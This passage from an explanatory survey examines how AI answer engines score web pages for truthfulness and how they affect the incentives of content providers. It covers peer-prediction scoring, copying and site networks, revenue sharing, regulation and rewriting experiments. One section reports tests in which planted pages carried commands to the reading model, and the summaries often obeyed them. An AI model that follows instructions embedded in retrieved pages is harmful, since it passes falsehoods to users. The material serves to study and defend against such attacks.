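where π is the probability that a claim is true and α is a page's coverage, the share of claims on which it takes a stance. The last quantity, η, is the page's informativeness, which is its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. A page that supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has an informativeness of 0.6.

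Suppose half of the claims are true, and two pages cover all of them, each with an informativeness of 0.6. Each page's expected score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, the same as for the careful workers. If one provider halves its informativeness to 0.3, for example by reversing a quarter of its stances, its expected score falls to 0.09. A provider that ignores the evidence has an informativeness of 0 and an expected score of 0.

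The other two quantities can lower the scores of accurate pages. A page that covers only half of the claims also scores 0.09, even if it honestly reports everything it knows. If 95% of the claims are true, the score of two honest pages falls from 0.18 to 0.03, because they would agree on most unrelated claims anyway. A fixed threshold could therefore remove good pages when there is little dispute about the answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest adapting the threshold to the type of query.

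### What the proofs cover

In the model, each provider decides whether to do research and then how to report what it finds. Jiang and colleagues prove that a page can't be more informative than the evidence behind it, and that only honest reporting makes it equally informative. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected score, as long as the other pages are informative on average.

A provider cares about its score only as a way to appear in the answer. If a place in the answer is worth v and research costs c, the provider's payoff is v times its chance of reaching the threshold, minus c if it does the research. With a low enough threshold, TTS becomes informed truthful as the number of claims grows. A better-placed threshold gives a version of strong truthfulness, in which honesty also beats any strategy that changes at least a given share of the page's stances. In the example, a threshold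 of 0.135 is halfway between the honest page's 0.18 and the blurred page's 0.09. With enough claims, this threshold almost always admits the honest page and excludes the blurred one.

In this example, the paper's formula requires about 8,200 claims to guarantee that a provider gains at most 5% of v by reversing a quarter or more of its stances. An answer a few paragraphs long might contain a few dozen. The formula is a worst-case bound, and far fewer claims may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

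An alternative rule needs only three claims. The engine includes each page with probability a + b·w, which rises steadily with the page's score, w. Honest research is then the best choice if it costs little enough. Scores range from −1 to 1, so b must be at most 0.5 to keep every probability between 0 and 1. At that limit, the engine includes the honest page 59% of the time and a page that ignores the evidence 50% of the time. Research is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 9% of the value of inclusion, and users see many uninformed pages.

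When inclusion requires reaching a threshold and there are few claims to score, the strategy with the highest average score doesn't always have the best chance of inclusion. A provider whose honest page would usually fall just short might do better with an erratic one that sometimes scores high by luck. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stronger property that would solve this problem by making honesty at least as likely as any other strategy to reach every threshold. Only scoring rules with a fairly simple form can have this property.

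### Tests with planted falsehoods

Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news, drugs and sports records. For each question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote seven pages. Four were faithful paraphrases of a reference passage, and one was a short but correct summary. Another was deceptive, with at least 15 invented details, and the last promoted a false answer and contained commands to the model that would read it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did the scoring and wrote the answers.

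The table gives the share of final answers that a language model judged correct.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of all pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary with an instruction to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rewritten from claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

TTS also raised the share of claims in the answer that matched the reference, from 41% with the plain summary to 76% on Natural Questions, and from 49% to 86% on ClashEval. On samples of 300 questions, TTS kept a large lead when the same model wrote the pages and ran the scoring. The plain summaries did badly even though five of the seven pages were truthful, probably because the model often followed the planted commands. TTS's advantage could be smaller with models that resist such commands better.

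On Natural Questions, the faithful pages scored between 0.10 and 0.11 on average, the page with commands 0.03, and the deceptive page 0.02. The short correct page averaged only 0.04 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on ClashEval, both below the threshold of 0.06, mainly because its coverage was low. This rule would give providers a reason to pad concise pages with facts that other pages also mention.

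In a separate ClashEval test, Jiang and colleagues added four pages that instructed the model to record a contradiction for every claim. A majority rule gave these pages the highest scores, above 0.9, and gave the truthful pages negative scores. TTS gave the four pages almost exactly 0 and the truthful pages about 0.03. Answers were correct 74% of the time with TTS and 10% with the majority rule. However, the researchers had lowered the threshold to 0.01 for this test. At the usual 0.06, the average truthful page would also have fallen below the threshold.

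Another test used 43 questions with real web pages. The researchers added commands to one inaccurate page per question and generated another deceptive page where necessary. TTS answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for the best alternatives. But the deceptive pages had an average score of 0.047, barely below the 0.049 of the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages. Most of the conflicts in this set come from outdated facts or small discrepancies, and about 23% of its labels looked doubtful when a language model rechecked them, so the results are weak evidence for or against TTS.

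TTS cost about 7 cents per question in the main tests. An engine could reduce the total cost by scoring only a sample of questions and building a reputation for each source. Providers did not rewrite their pages in response to TTS in any of the tests. A later section covers experiments in which providers do respond to the engine, including one where the engine credits checkable content in rewrites.

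### Copying pays better than research

The proofs assume that two pages agree on a claim only because both have evidence about it. On the web, providers can read one another's pages before they write their own.

Suppose three independent pages each have an informativeness of 0.6, and the headphone maker is about to add a fourth. If it tests its earbuds and reports honestly with the same informativeness, its expected score is 0.18. If it instead rewords one of the existing pages, it agrees with that page on 100% of matching claims and 50% of unrelated ones, so it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against that page. It still scores 0.18 against each of the other two, for an average of 0.29. Copying therefore scores higher than honest research and takes almost no work.

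The main experiment can't reveal this problem, because its four faithful pages are paraphrases of a single passage. TTS may have given them high scores as much for being copies as for being true. If the experiment had used four paraphrases of a false passage and one independent correct page, TTS would probably have given the false pages the high scores.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates violate the assumption and propose removing them before scoring. That works for reprints, but a page that a language model has reworded is much harder to recognise. Pages about the same event can also look alike when each has its own evidence. Two newspapers that separately phone the fire service about a fire provide two confirmations, whereas two that rewrite the same agency report provide only one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) warns that a filter that groups reports by event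 would treat these cases the same. The paper therefore uses the independence of reports as its signal, rather than the reputation of outlets, much as newsrooms require two independent sources.

Telling the model to count repeated evidence only once may not be enough either. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that this instruction can make a model underweight evidence that isn't a copy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that aggregating evidence reliably requires knowing where each piece came from and what it depends on. Three AI agents that send separate messages may be much less independent than they appear if they use the same search index or upstream tool.

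Providers don't have to copy one another directly to agree. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction fails when participants can coordinate on an easy-to-obtain signal instead of the one the designer wants. Student graders could judge essays by their length, for example. For web pages, the easy signal could be a manufacturer's press release or a popular language model's answer. Two providers who ask the same model about the battery life of a pair of earbuds will tend to agree, even if neither has tested them.

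The expected-score formula also assumes that pages choose their topics independently. Suppose two pages support every claim about the same half of the topics, true or false, and say nothing about the rest. Both support the same claim 50% of the time. On two unrelated claims, both take the same stance only 25% of the time, because one or both are often silent. Each page gets the difference, 0.25, from the other without containing any information about what is true. In the experiments, the model had instructions to record silence very sparingly, which reduces this effect. But product pages tend to cover the same few topics, and this part of the score would reward them for it.

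### Networks of sites

The four uninformative pages in the collusion test contradicted every claim, which is the behaviour the subtracted term cancels. A network of sites with one owner could instead publish the same false story in different words. Suppose its pages follow a script that supports half of the claims and contradicts the other half, regardless of which are true, and the three independent honest pages are the same as before.

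| Pages using the script | Score of each honest page | Score of each page using the script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

With just two pages, the network outscores three honest sources. The first row also shows how much it helps to recognise the pages as copies and keep only one. A network can copy the truth on most claims and lie only where lying is profitable. A script that reversed the truth on every claim would score worse, because the honest pages would contradict it.

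Earlier peer prediction mechanisms relied on keeping participants apart. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that workers don't know who else is labelling the same image, and so can't collude. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) assigns tasks at random because workers who recognise a shared set of tasks could coordinate in more complicated ways than always giving the same answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, by measuring how much one model's answer helps predict another's. The people running that test can choose the questions and control what each model sees. An answer engine has much less control, since anyone can type a question and see which pages it cites.

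*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of mechanisms in which participants evaluate one another, reports that groups can manipulate most of them and that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible. It suggests that a mechanism should at least not encourage collusion. TTS arguably does encourage it on the open web, because a second site increases the score of the first. An engine could make small networks of sites less useful by comparing each page with a random sample from a much larger pool, although the pool might contain many copies.

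### Lone dissenters and interested sellers

Sometimes a single page is right and the others are wrong. Suppose ten shops repeat the manufacturer's claim of ten hours of battery life, and one reviewer measures six. TTS judges whole pages, so the engine would probably keep the review if it agrees with the shops about everything else. It may drop a review that mostly corrects common errors. A reviewer who can see what the shops say would score better by repeating it.

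Jiang and colleagues reply that if ten sources make one claim, one makes another, and nothing else is known, the method has no basis for preferring the one. They also point out that TTS doesn't penalise unusual claims that contradict nobody. If only the reviewer measures how well the earbuds stay in during a run, the other pages don't mention it, and the final answer can still include the measurement. But the measurement doesn't raise the reviewer's score, and an invented one would be treated the same way. This leaves the earlier problem that inventing first-hand evidence is easier than testing.

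A seller also has a reason to lie about particular claims. Shnayder and colleagues state that peer prediction excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. TTS similarly assumes that a place in the answer is worth the same to the provider regardless of the answer's content. With an honest score of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.06, the headphone maker could reverse up to a third of its stances and still expect to reach the threshold. It could therefore gain by lying about battery life if that one false statement sold more earbuds than ten true statements about the case and the cable.

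### Adding information from outside the pages

As their main remedy for lone dissenters, Jiang and colleagues propose giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources. Their proofs still hold if the engine fixes the weights before it scores the pages. New throwaway sites would then have little influence, but so would small makers, which would depend on better-known sites to confirm their claims.

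The engine could estimate reputations from the pages themselves. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) cross-checks sources against one another to estimate their reliability, then takes a weighted majority vote. Sources that copy one another could distort these estimates in the same way. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses one model to answer the question from each page separately and a second to look for contradictions between the answers. It then keeps a consistent set of pages, favouring those the search system ranked higher. This limits the influence of low-ranked pages, but it gives providers, who already compete for rank, another reason to manipulate the ranking.

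*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) looks for the commercial motives that corroboration leaves out. It rates each page from 0 to 1 on four features and combines them as

(I · A · O · P)^¼

where I is the page's stake in the question, A is how strongly it promotes one side, O is how poorly it discloses its interests, and P is how independent it appears. A review site that hides its commissions might get 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.75, for a score of 0.87. A maker that openly reviews its own earbuds gets 0, because it hides nothing. The score tells an engine which pages to examine first and isn't a probability that a page is false. So far it is a pilot in which one person rated the pages.

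The engine could also check some of the claims. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme that checks each report against a trusted evaluation with some probability and pays a fixed reward otherwise. The simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees and needs fewer trusted evaluations than a large class of peer prediction mechanisms. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale of online labelling. An answer engine could manage with fewer checks if it dropped a whole page after finding a false claim on it, as with the earlier audits. It could afford to buy the earbuds and time the battery for a popular product, but it could not afford to test most of the claims on the web this way.

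## Models of whether providers still have reason to write

The models so far mostly assume that providers keep publishing. But the headphone maker can skip the running test, close its site to the engine's crawler (the program that fetches pages), or stop writing about earbuds. A test costs money, and the maker expects to earn it back from people who visit its page. If the engine reports the result and people don't visit, the maker loses that income even when the answer is accurate and cites the page.

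### Effort when fewer people look

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, model how much effort providers make for a single search query. Each provider chooses an effort x between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that someone who looks at its listing will click it. The engine ranks pages by effort, and people look at the page at rank j with probability pⱼ, which is highest at the top. The provider's payoff is

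u = x·pⱼ − γ·x^β

The first term is clicks, each worth 1, and the second is the cost of effort. Because β is above 1, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

For example, suppose there are two providers, and people always look at the first page and look at the second 60% of the time. A provider's payoff is its effort times the probability that people look at its page, minus the square of its effort. A provider that is sure of second place does best with an effort of 0.3, which earns 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.3² = 0.09. One that is sure of first place does best with 0.5, which earns 0.25. But the second provider can then go slightly above 0.5 and take first place. They keep overtaking each other until effort reaches 0.9, where first place earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, no more than second place. One of them then drops back to 0.3, the other lowers its effort to 0.5, and the cycle repeats.

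The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. Wu and colleagues prove that if all providers have the same costs, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which each picks its effort at random from the same range. In the example, the range is 0.3 to 0.9, the average is 0.65, and every effort in the range earns 0.09. Wu and colleagues compare this with news outlets that put more work into some topics than others, so different outlets come first for different searches.

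If an AI summary halves both chances of being seen, the range falls to between 0.15 and 0.45 and the average to 0.33. Each provider's earnings fall by three quarters, to 0.0225. Halving exposure multiplies effort by 0.5^(1/(β−1)), so effort halves when β = 2 but falls by only 9% when β = 8. At β = 8, effort is a small burden up to a point and then suddenly a very large one, so providers stop near that point whatever the reward.

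### How a summary changes what people look at

To estimate the probabilities, Wu and colleagues built a mock search engine and recruited 50 people, who each did 24 searches. Half the searches were for facts, such as the capital of Kenya, and half were on open questions, such as how to sleep better. The first eight searches had no AI summary, the next eight had one without citations, and the last eight had one that cited four pages.

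| Chance that people look | No summary | Summary without citations | Summary citing four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Fifth result | 42% | 23% | 16% |
| Tenth result | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Average number of links looked at | 4.66 | 3.10 | 3.82 |

The percentages in the last column are for pages the summary didn't cite, while the average also includes the links inside the summary. People looked at the first of those links 73% of the time and the fourth 15% of the time. Citations recovered a little under half of the attention the summary had taken away. Everyone saw the three versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences. A later section covers measurements on real search engines.

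### Citations and payments as incentives

An engine can use citations to restore some of the lost incentive. Based on the experiment's figures, a link at a random place in the summary raises the first result's chance of being seen from 76% to 89%, and the ninth's from 14% to 49%. Wu and colleagues propose setting citation rates so that every page except the last gets the same expected gain, and the last gets none. The first result must then be cited about 2.6 times as often as the ninth, because it gains less from each citation.

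The two-provider example shows why the last page gets nothing. With the summary in place, average effort is 0.326. If the engine adds 0.05 to the first page's chance of being seen, average effort rises to 0.357. Adding the same 0.05 to the second page's chance raises average effort only to 0.327, because a provider then loses less by coming last.

In the other mechanism, the engine pays the provider at rank j an amount cⱼ per unit of effort x, so the provider earns x·(pⱼ + cⱼ) before costs. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on costs, paying the same rate at every rank except the last is optimal. If providers fall into two groups so different in ability that they never compete for the same ranks, one rate per group is enough. For citations, Wu and colleagues prove only that the rule is better than having none, and they rely on simulations to claim that it is close to the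 best possible.

"Best" here means best for the engine, which maximizes

α × user welfare − payments to providers

User welfare is the attractiveness of the pages users view plus the quality of the summary, which depends on the average effort of all providers. The engine's objective includes this welfare only as revenue, converted by the constant α, and leaves out providers' earnings.

Wu and colleagues simulated ten providers, three of whom had twice the costs of the other seven, under 35 combinations of β and how fast the summary improves with its sources. A capable summary could raise user welfare at first. But after providers adjusted their effort, welfare was lower than with no summary in all 35 cases, even though the summary cited every page equally often. Adding both mechanisms raised long-run profit in every case they tried, and in most cases profit was higher than with no summary.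 The exceptions were mainly engines with a low α, which gain little from paying providers. The gains were largest when β was low and effort responded strongly to rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend strong incentives for specialised and academic subjects and expect payments to do little for lifestyle topics.

The model assumes that the engine can see effort and rank pages by it. It also treats effort and attractiveness as the same thing, so a headline that tempts people to click counts as quality. A payment per unit of attractiveness would reward the headphone maker as much for an invented endorsement as for a test on runners.

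### When the web falls below replacement

Chan (2026) argues in *AI and the Collapse of the www* that an answer engine can make costly open-web information "subcritical", meaning existing content no longer brings in enough to produce its own replacement. This can happen even if all content is truthful, all answers are accurate and all users are rational. The engine doesn't bear the full loss from content that will be missing later, so it sends too few visitors back to the sources. A scoring rule that rewards truth, like the one in the previous section, wouldn't solve this.

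Visits also show which sources people find useful. When visits fall, conventional search has less of this information and gets worse, so more people turn to AI answers and visits fall further. Chan proposes four remedies: royalties that replace the income from lost visitors, audited records of where information comes from, audits of human information, and compensation for "keystone" topics, a name that recalls the species an ecosystem depends on.

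Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, gives a threshold of this kind as a formula, in a separate model. The extraction rate e is the share of a page's value that engines keep instead of returning it as visits. The web that engines can crawl survives only if

π·r·(1 − e)·μ(e) > λ₀ + δ·e

The left side is the rate at which new content appears, where r is what a provider earns per unit of quality with full traffic, μ is the total quality of the pages still open to crawlers, and π is how much content each unit of income pays for. The right side is the rate at which content loses its value. It rises with e because providers move from lasting content, which an engine can easily summarize, to content such as live data.

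Providers can also leave by closing their sites to crawlers and relying on subscriptions or licences. A provider with quality θ earns r(1 − e)θ if it stays open and ωθ − κ if it closes. In Peyronnet's worked example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.3. The best provider, with θ = 1, would earn 0.3 by closing, so it leaves once e is above 0.7. A provider with θ = 0.5 would earn nothing by closing, so it never leaves. The best providers therefore leave first as e rises. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rest of the example works out as follows.

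| Extraction rate | Providers still open | Rate of new content | Rate of loss | Long-run volume, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 33% |
| 0.72 | 94% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 |

The threshold is about 0.74. A single engine that optimizes for the long run chooses an extraction rate of 0.54. Two such engines choose 0.62, five choose 0.69 and fifty choose 0.72, because each gets the whole benefit of its own extraction but bears only part of the damage. Engines that optimize only for today's answers do worse. With seven or more of them in this example, keeping everything is each engine's best choice whatever the others do, and the crawlable web disappears.

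Users do little to limit direct answers. Peyronnet assumes that users prefer more direct answers for any given state of the web, but shows that a rate of direct answers at or below the one a single far-sighted engine would choose serves them best in the long run. An engine that adjusts its answers to current user satisfaction could pass the threshold without any warning in its data.

Peyronnet chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, so 0.74 doesn't measure how close the real web is to a collapse. Peyronnet also assumes a constant cost of producing content.

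### Cheaper writing

AI may lower that cost. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, models creators who enter the market if their expected traffic covers a fixed cost. An AI of strength φ takes a share φ/(1 + φ) of users and also cuts the cost of entry by a fraction η. The number of creators is then the number without AI divided by

(1 − η)(1 + φ)

If φ is 0.5, AI takes a third of the users. The number of creators then falls by 17% if AI also cuts costs by 20%, but rises by a third if it cuts costs by half.

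Krasowski finds that while AI is weak, improving it and making content cheaper to produce both lower the average quality of what people consume. Better AI draws users away from traditional websites before its own answers are good enough to make up for the loss, and cheaper production brings in more creators, but mostly low-quality ones. Once AI is strong enough, both changes raise average quality, because the AI combines its sources into a better answer and cheaper production gives it more sources.

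How optimistic this is for answer engines depends on what the sources add. In the model, every additional source, even a poor one, improves the AI's answer, and creators can't choose their quality. AI is also much more likely to reduce the cost of writing a review of earbuds than the cost of testing them. If it makes summaries of other people's tests cheaper to produce and takes traffic from everyone, the number of pages could rise while the number of tests falls.

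### When providers agree to share

In Peyronnet's model, providers compare staying open with leaving. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) adds a payment for staying. It studies platforms like YouTube or Medium, where creators decide how good to make their work and how much of it the platform's AI may use. Human and AI content split users' attention in proportion to quality, and the AI's quality depends on what creators share. The platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to creators who share, in proportion to the quality each contributes.

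A creator with quality xᵢ does best to share everything if ρ is above

τᵢ = xᵢ / (total quality of human content + quality of the AI built from the others' content)

and to share nothing if ρ is below it. A dominant creator has a high threshold, because sharing strengthens a competitor that mostly takes attention from that creator. If a large brand has a quality of 6 and four small makers have 1 each, and nobody shares yet, the brand needs 60% of the AI revenue to go to creators before it will share. Each small maker needs only 10%.

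Sharing can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose five equally good creators divide 100 units of traffic, the AI is as good as everything they share put together, and the platform returns 25% of its AI revenue:

- if nobody shares, each creator earns 20;
- if only one shares, it earns 20.8 and the others earn 16.7;
- if all share, each earns 12.5;
- if one holds out while the others share, it earns 11.1.

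Each creator does better by sharing whatever the rest do, and all five end up worse off than if none had.

The right to refuse gets creators some payment, because each would withhold its work if the platform paid nothing. But once all five are sharing, the platform can keep them by returning only a little over 11% of its AI revenue, which leaves each with about 11.1. Restoring each to 20 would take all of that revenue. Creators who negotiate as a group could threaten to withhold everything and ask for much more than 11%. Peyronnet makes a similar case for collective bargaining, since an engine loses little when one small provider leaves.

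The example holds quality fixed and, like the full model, assumes that people come to the platform for the human content. If AI answers attracted new users, everyone could gain from sharing.

### Dividing revenue by contribution

An engine that shares revenue has to decide how much each source contributed. The standard method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The engine adds the sources one at a time in every possible order, records how much each raises the value of the answer when it joins, and pays each source the average of its increases.

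Suppose an answer about running earbuds earns 6 cents if the engine uses only an independent review, 4 cents if it uses only the maker's page, and 8 cents rather than 10 if it uses both, because the two sources partly overlap.

| Order | Review adds | Maker's page adds |
|---|---|---|
| Review first | 6 | 2 |
| Maker's page first | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The payments add up to the full 8 cents, and neither source loses credit for the overlap just because the engine read it second. A source that adds no value in any reading order is paid nothing.

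An exact calculation needs the value of an answer for every subset of sources. Three cited pages have 8 subsets, but the 26 pages that ChatGPT read per question in Chen and Koudas's test have about 67 million. Peyronnet points to work on approximations for generative search. Measuring the value of an answer is a harder problem. If a language model scores it, a page full of confidently stated fabrications may appear to add a lot. And if the engine's model learned the facts in training and could have answered without any sources, even the newspaper that first reported them may seem to add nothing.

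The Shapley value also rewards copies. If another site publishes a reworded version of the review that is just as useful to the engine, the two versions get 2.67 cents each, so the reviewer loses almost half of the original 5 cents to a site that did no testing. The maker's page also falls to 2.67 cents. If the reviewer instead publishes both versions, the reviewer's total rises to 5.33 cents, so a provider can earn more by publishing the same work twice.

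### Payments and opt-outs in late 2026

Under the oldest arrangement, a licence, an AI company pays a publisher an agreed sum for access. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) cites a reported price of about $250 million for OpenAI's deal covering The Wall Street Journal. A fixed fee pays for past work and doesn't depend on the quality of future articles. Peyronnet proposes tying the fee to a publisher's flow of new content, which would support the renewal that the model depends on.

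An AI company could also buy directly from writers, but only the writers know what their work costs them. Ai and colleagues design a purchase scheme in which writers do best by reporting their costs honestly. Like a Myerson auction in reverse, the scheme buys less from writers who report higher costs. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, a company minimizing its spending treats a reported cost of $4 as if it were $8. In the same model, buying through a large intermediary, such as a data broker or publishing group, lowers both the company's revenue and social welfare, so the large licences that companies sign may not be the most efficient way to pay for writing.

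Newer schemes charge by use. According to *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (October 2026), Cloudflare and Amazon's AWS both let publishers charge AI crawlers for access. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers for "delivered value", with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and the USA TODAY Company among its first partners. Microsoft's marketplace is the closest of these schemes to the revenue sharing in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* argues that articles and web pages are the wrong unit to charge for, because engines take individual facts and comments from them. It proposes payment for smaller blocks of content.

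Publishers who don't want to sell their content can try to block an engine, but Zhao and Berman (2025) point out in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that competitors can then take the referrals the blocking publisher would have received.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has tried to reduce what publishers lose by opting out. Its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), in force since 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google may not rank publishers lower in ordinary results for opting out. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to provide the control, and three more months to make it work page by page. Google had begun to introduce parts of the control by August. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*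 (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer it worldwide.

According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, Google must also give publishers clear attribution, an easily visible link, and data on how people engage with their material in AI features. The data would restore, at least for publishers, some of the measurement that Chan expects AI answers to destroy. A companion rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires objective and non-discriminatory ranking, including in AI features.

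The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining power. Keinan and Ben-Porat's model suggests the effect will be small for publishers who act alone. A newspaper that opts out keeps its place in the ordinary results, but Google can still build the summary above them from rival newspapers' articles.

In Peyronnet's model, lowering the exit cost κ from 0.3 to 0.1 has mixed effects. The best providers leave at an extraction rate of 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the collapse threshold drops from 0.74 to 0.56. But a single far-sighted engine then lowers its rate from 0.54 to 0.50 to keep those providers. The model treats leaving as a complete break with the engine, so it fits the UK rule only loosely. Peyronnet would prefer a legally binding third option, in which a provider states its terms, such as a citation or a price, and the engine may crawl only if it accepts them.

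### Would paying by use invite gaming?

Providers would probably game each payment scheme in a different way. Under payment per crawl, the engine pays before it has read the page. A provider can earn more by splitting one article into five or by changing pages often so that crawlers return. Peyronnet notes that a price is not a sign of quality by itself. It separates good pages from bad ones only if the engine has a credible estimate of what a page is worth and refuses to pay more. Fees for new content have a similar weakness because a language model can now produce a steady flow of it for almost nothing.

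Payment per citation increases the rewards of the competition providers are already in. In the first section's game with five equal pages, a provider gains about 13 points of credit if it is the only one to rewrite its page. If the rewrite costs 15, it isn't worthwhile. But if the engine adds a payment that makes each point worth 1.5, the gain rises to about 20 and the empty rewrite becomes worthwhile.

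Payments can also make honest work worthwhile, provided the engine checks what it pays for. In the earlier example, a tested figure costs the headphone maker 4, an invented one costs 1, and the engine discards 80% of inventions. If exposure is worth 3 for each figure the engine keeps, the maker loses on either kind. If the engine also pays 2 for each figure it keeps, the maker earns 1 on each tested figure and on average only breaks even on invented ones, so it runs the tests.

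An engine that pays providers can also penalize them by withholding money. In the earlier audit example, the engine had to catch 30% of invented claims when the maker risked only a citation worth 10. If a contract also lets the engine reclaim past payments worth 50, catching 5% is enough. This works only when the engine knows whom it is paying and can get the money back, which is hard with new sites. An engine could limit payments to established publishers, but then the small headphone maker would get no help with the cost of its test.

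## Experiments on what one provider gains by rewriting

The five-page game in the first section assumed that an empty rewrite doubles a page's weight in the answer. Since 2023, researchers have measured this effect by rewriting one page, leaving competing pages unchanged, and comparing the language model's answers before and after. In some tests the page more than doubles its share of the answer, and in others it loses citations. The results differ so much mainly because the studies test different parts of the engine and define a gain differently.

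### Five pages and nine rewrites

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries and had GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one using the top five Google results. They then rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways and compared the answers.

Their main measure is the share of the answer's words that the model attributes to a page, with less weight for passages that come later. The shares of the five pages add up to 100. Martinez lists these averages for the rewritten page:

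| Version of the page | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 |
| With added quotations | 27.2 |
| With added statistics | 25.2 |
| With more fluent wording | 24.7 |
| With cited sources | 24.6 |
| With repeated keywords | 17.7 |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is 41%, a figure marketers often repeat as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. But the model was already given the page, so the test leaves out the search step, where most pages drop out. The measure also counts words, and nobody observed whether readers clicked, so the figure doesn't mean 40% more traffic. A longer passage about the headphone maker's battery life might even give people less reason to visit its site.

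Because the shares add up to 100, the other four pages' combined share fell from 80.7 to 72.8. The effect also depended on a page's rank. With the cited-sources rewrite, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. That could help a small maker with a good page or, equally, the owner of a bad one, since the researchers didn't strictly require the added statistics and references to be true.

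They also tested 200 examples on Perplexity, uploading the pages as files. The best rewrite raised the share by 22%, so rewriting also worked on a deployed product, although Perplexity did not have to find the pages itself.

### Citation order in six domains

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) reported much less encouraging results in *C-SEO Bench*. They tested eight of the original rewrites, a combined rewrite, and a method that adds a short structured summary to the top of the page. Their benchmark has about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. They measured how many places earlier the model cites a page after the rewrite.

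When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, only three combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain. Puerto and colleagues count 54 combinations, although ten methods in six domains make 60. The added summary moved pages up by 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, and the combined rewrite moved them up by 0.18 in retail. No method helped significantly with web questions, news or debates. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers, no method helped significantly in any domain, and all ten lowered the average position of retail pages.

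Results for individual pages varied widely around these averages. In retail, the added summary left 61.0% of pages in the same position, moved 26.2% up and moved 12.8% down, so a provider using even the best method risked moving down.

Putting an unchanged page first in the model's context had a far larger effect than rewriting it. This moved the page up by 2.77 places in retail and by between 0.70 and 1.89 places in the other domains. In retail, putting the page second moved it up by 1.78 places, putting it third by 0.67, and putting it fourth had almost no effect. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimization, which tries to raise a page's rank, still matters more than rewriting for the model.

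This comparison slightly understates the value of rewriting, because any provider can quickly add a summary, but ranking first requires beating every rival. A high rank on Google may not be enough either. Chen and Koudas found that the engines they studied, including Google's own Gemini, almost never retrieved the pages that Google or Bing returned.

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the first study to the choice of measure. If a rewrite gets the headphone maker three sentences in an answer instead of one, but the model still cites it third, its share of the words rises and its citation rank stays the same. The difference in measures probably explains part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models and kinds of questions. Puerto and colleagues also say that the first study's position-adjusted scores generally fell, but the table above shows them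 rising for four of the five rewrites.

### When competitors adopt the same method

Puerto and colleagues also varied the adoption rate, the share of competing providers that use a method. For the two best methods in retail and video games, they raised the rate from one provider in ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero.

The average gain at the end of this curve, where everyone rewrites, is zero largely because of arithmetic. If ten pages fill ten places, one can move up only if another moves down. The average would be zero even if all ten pages had become much more useful, so the experiment can't show whether widespread rewriting helps readers or wastes effort.

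Providers may still have a reason to adopt the rewrite even as the gain from it shrinks. Suppose a page with the rewrite always ranks 0.4 places better on average than a page without it.

| Adopters out of ten | Change for each adopter | Change for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
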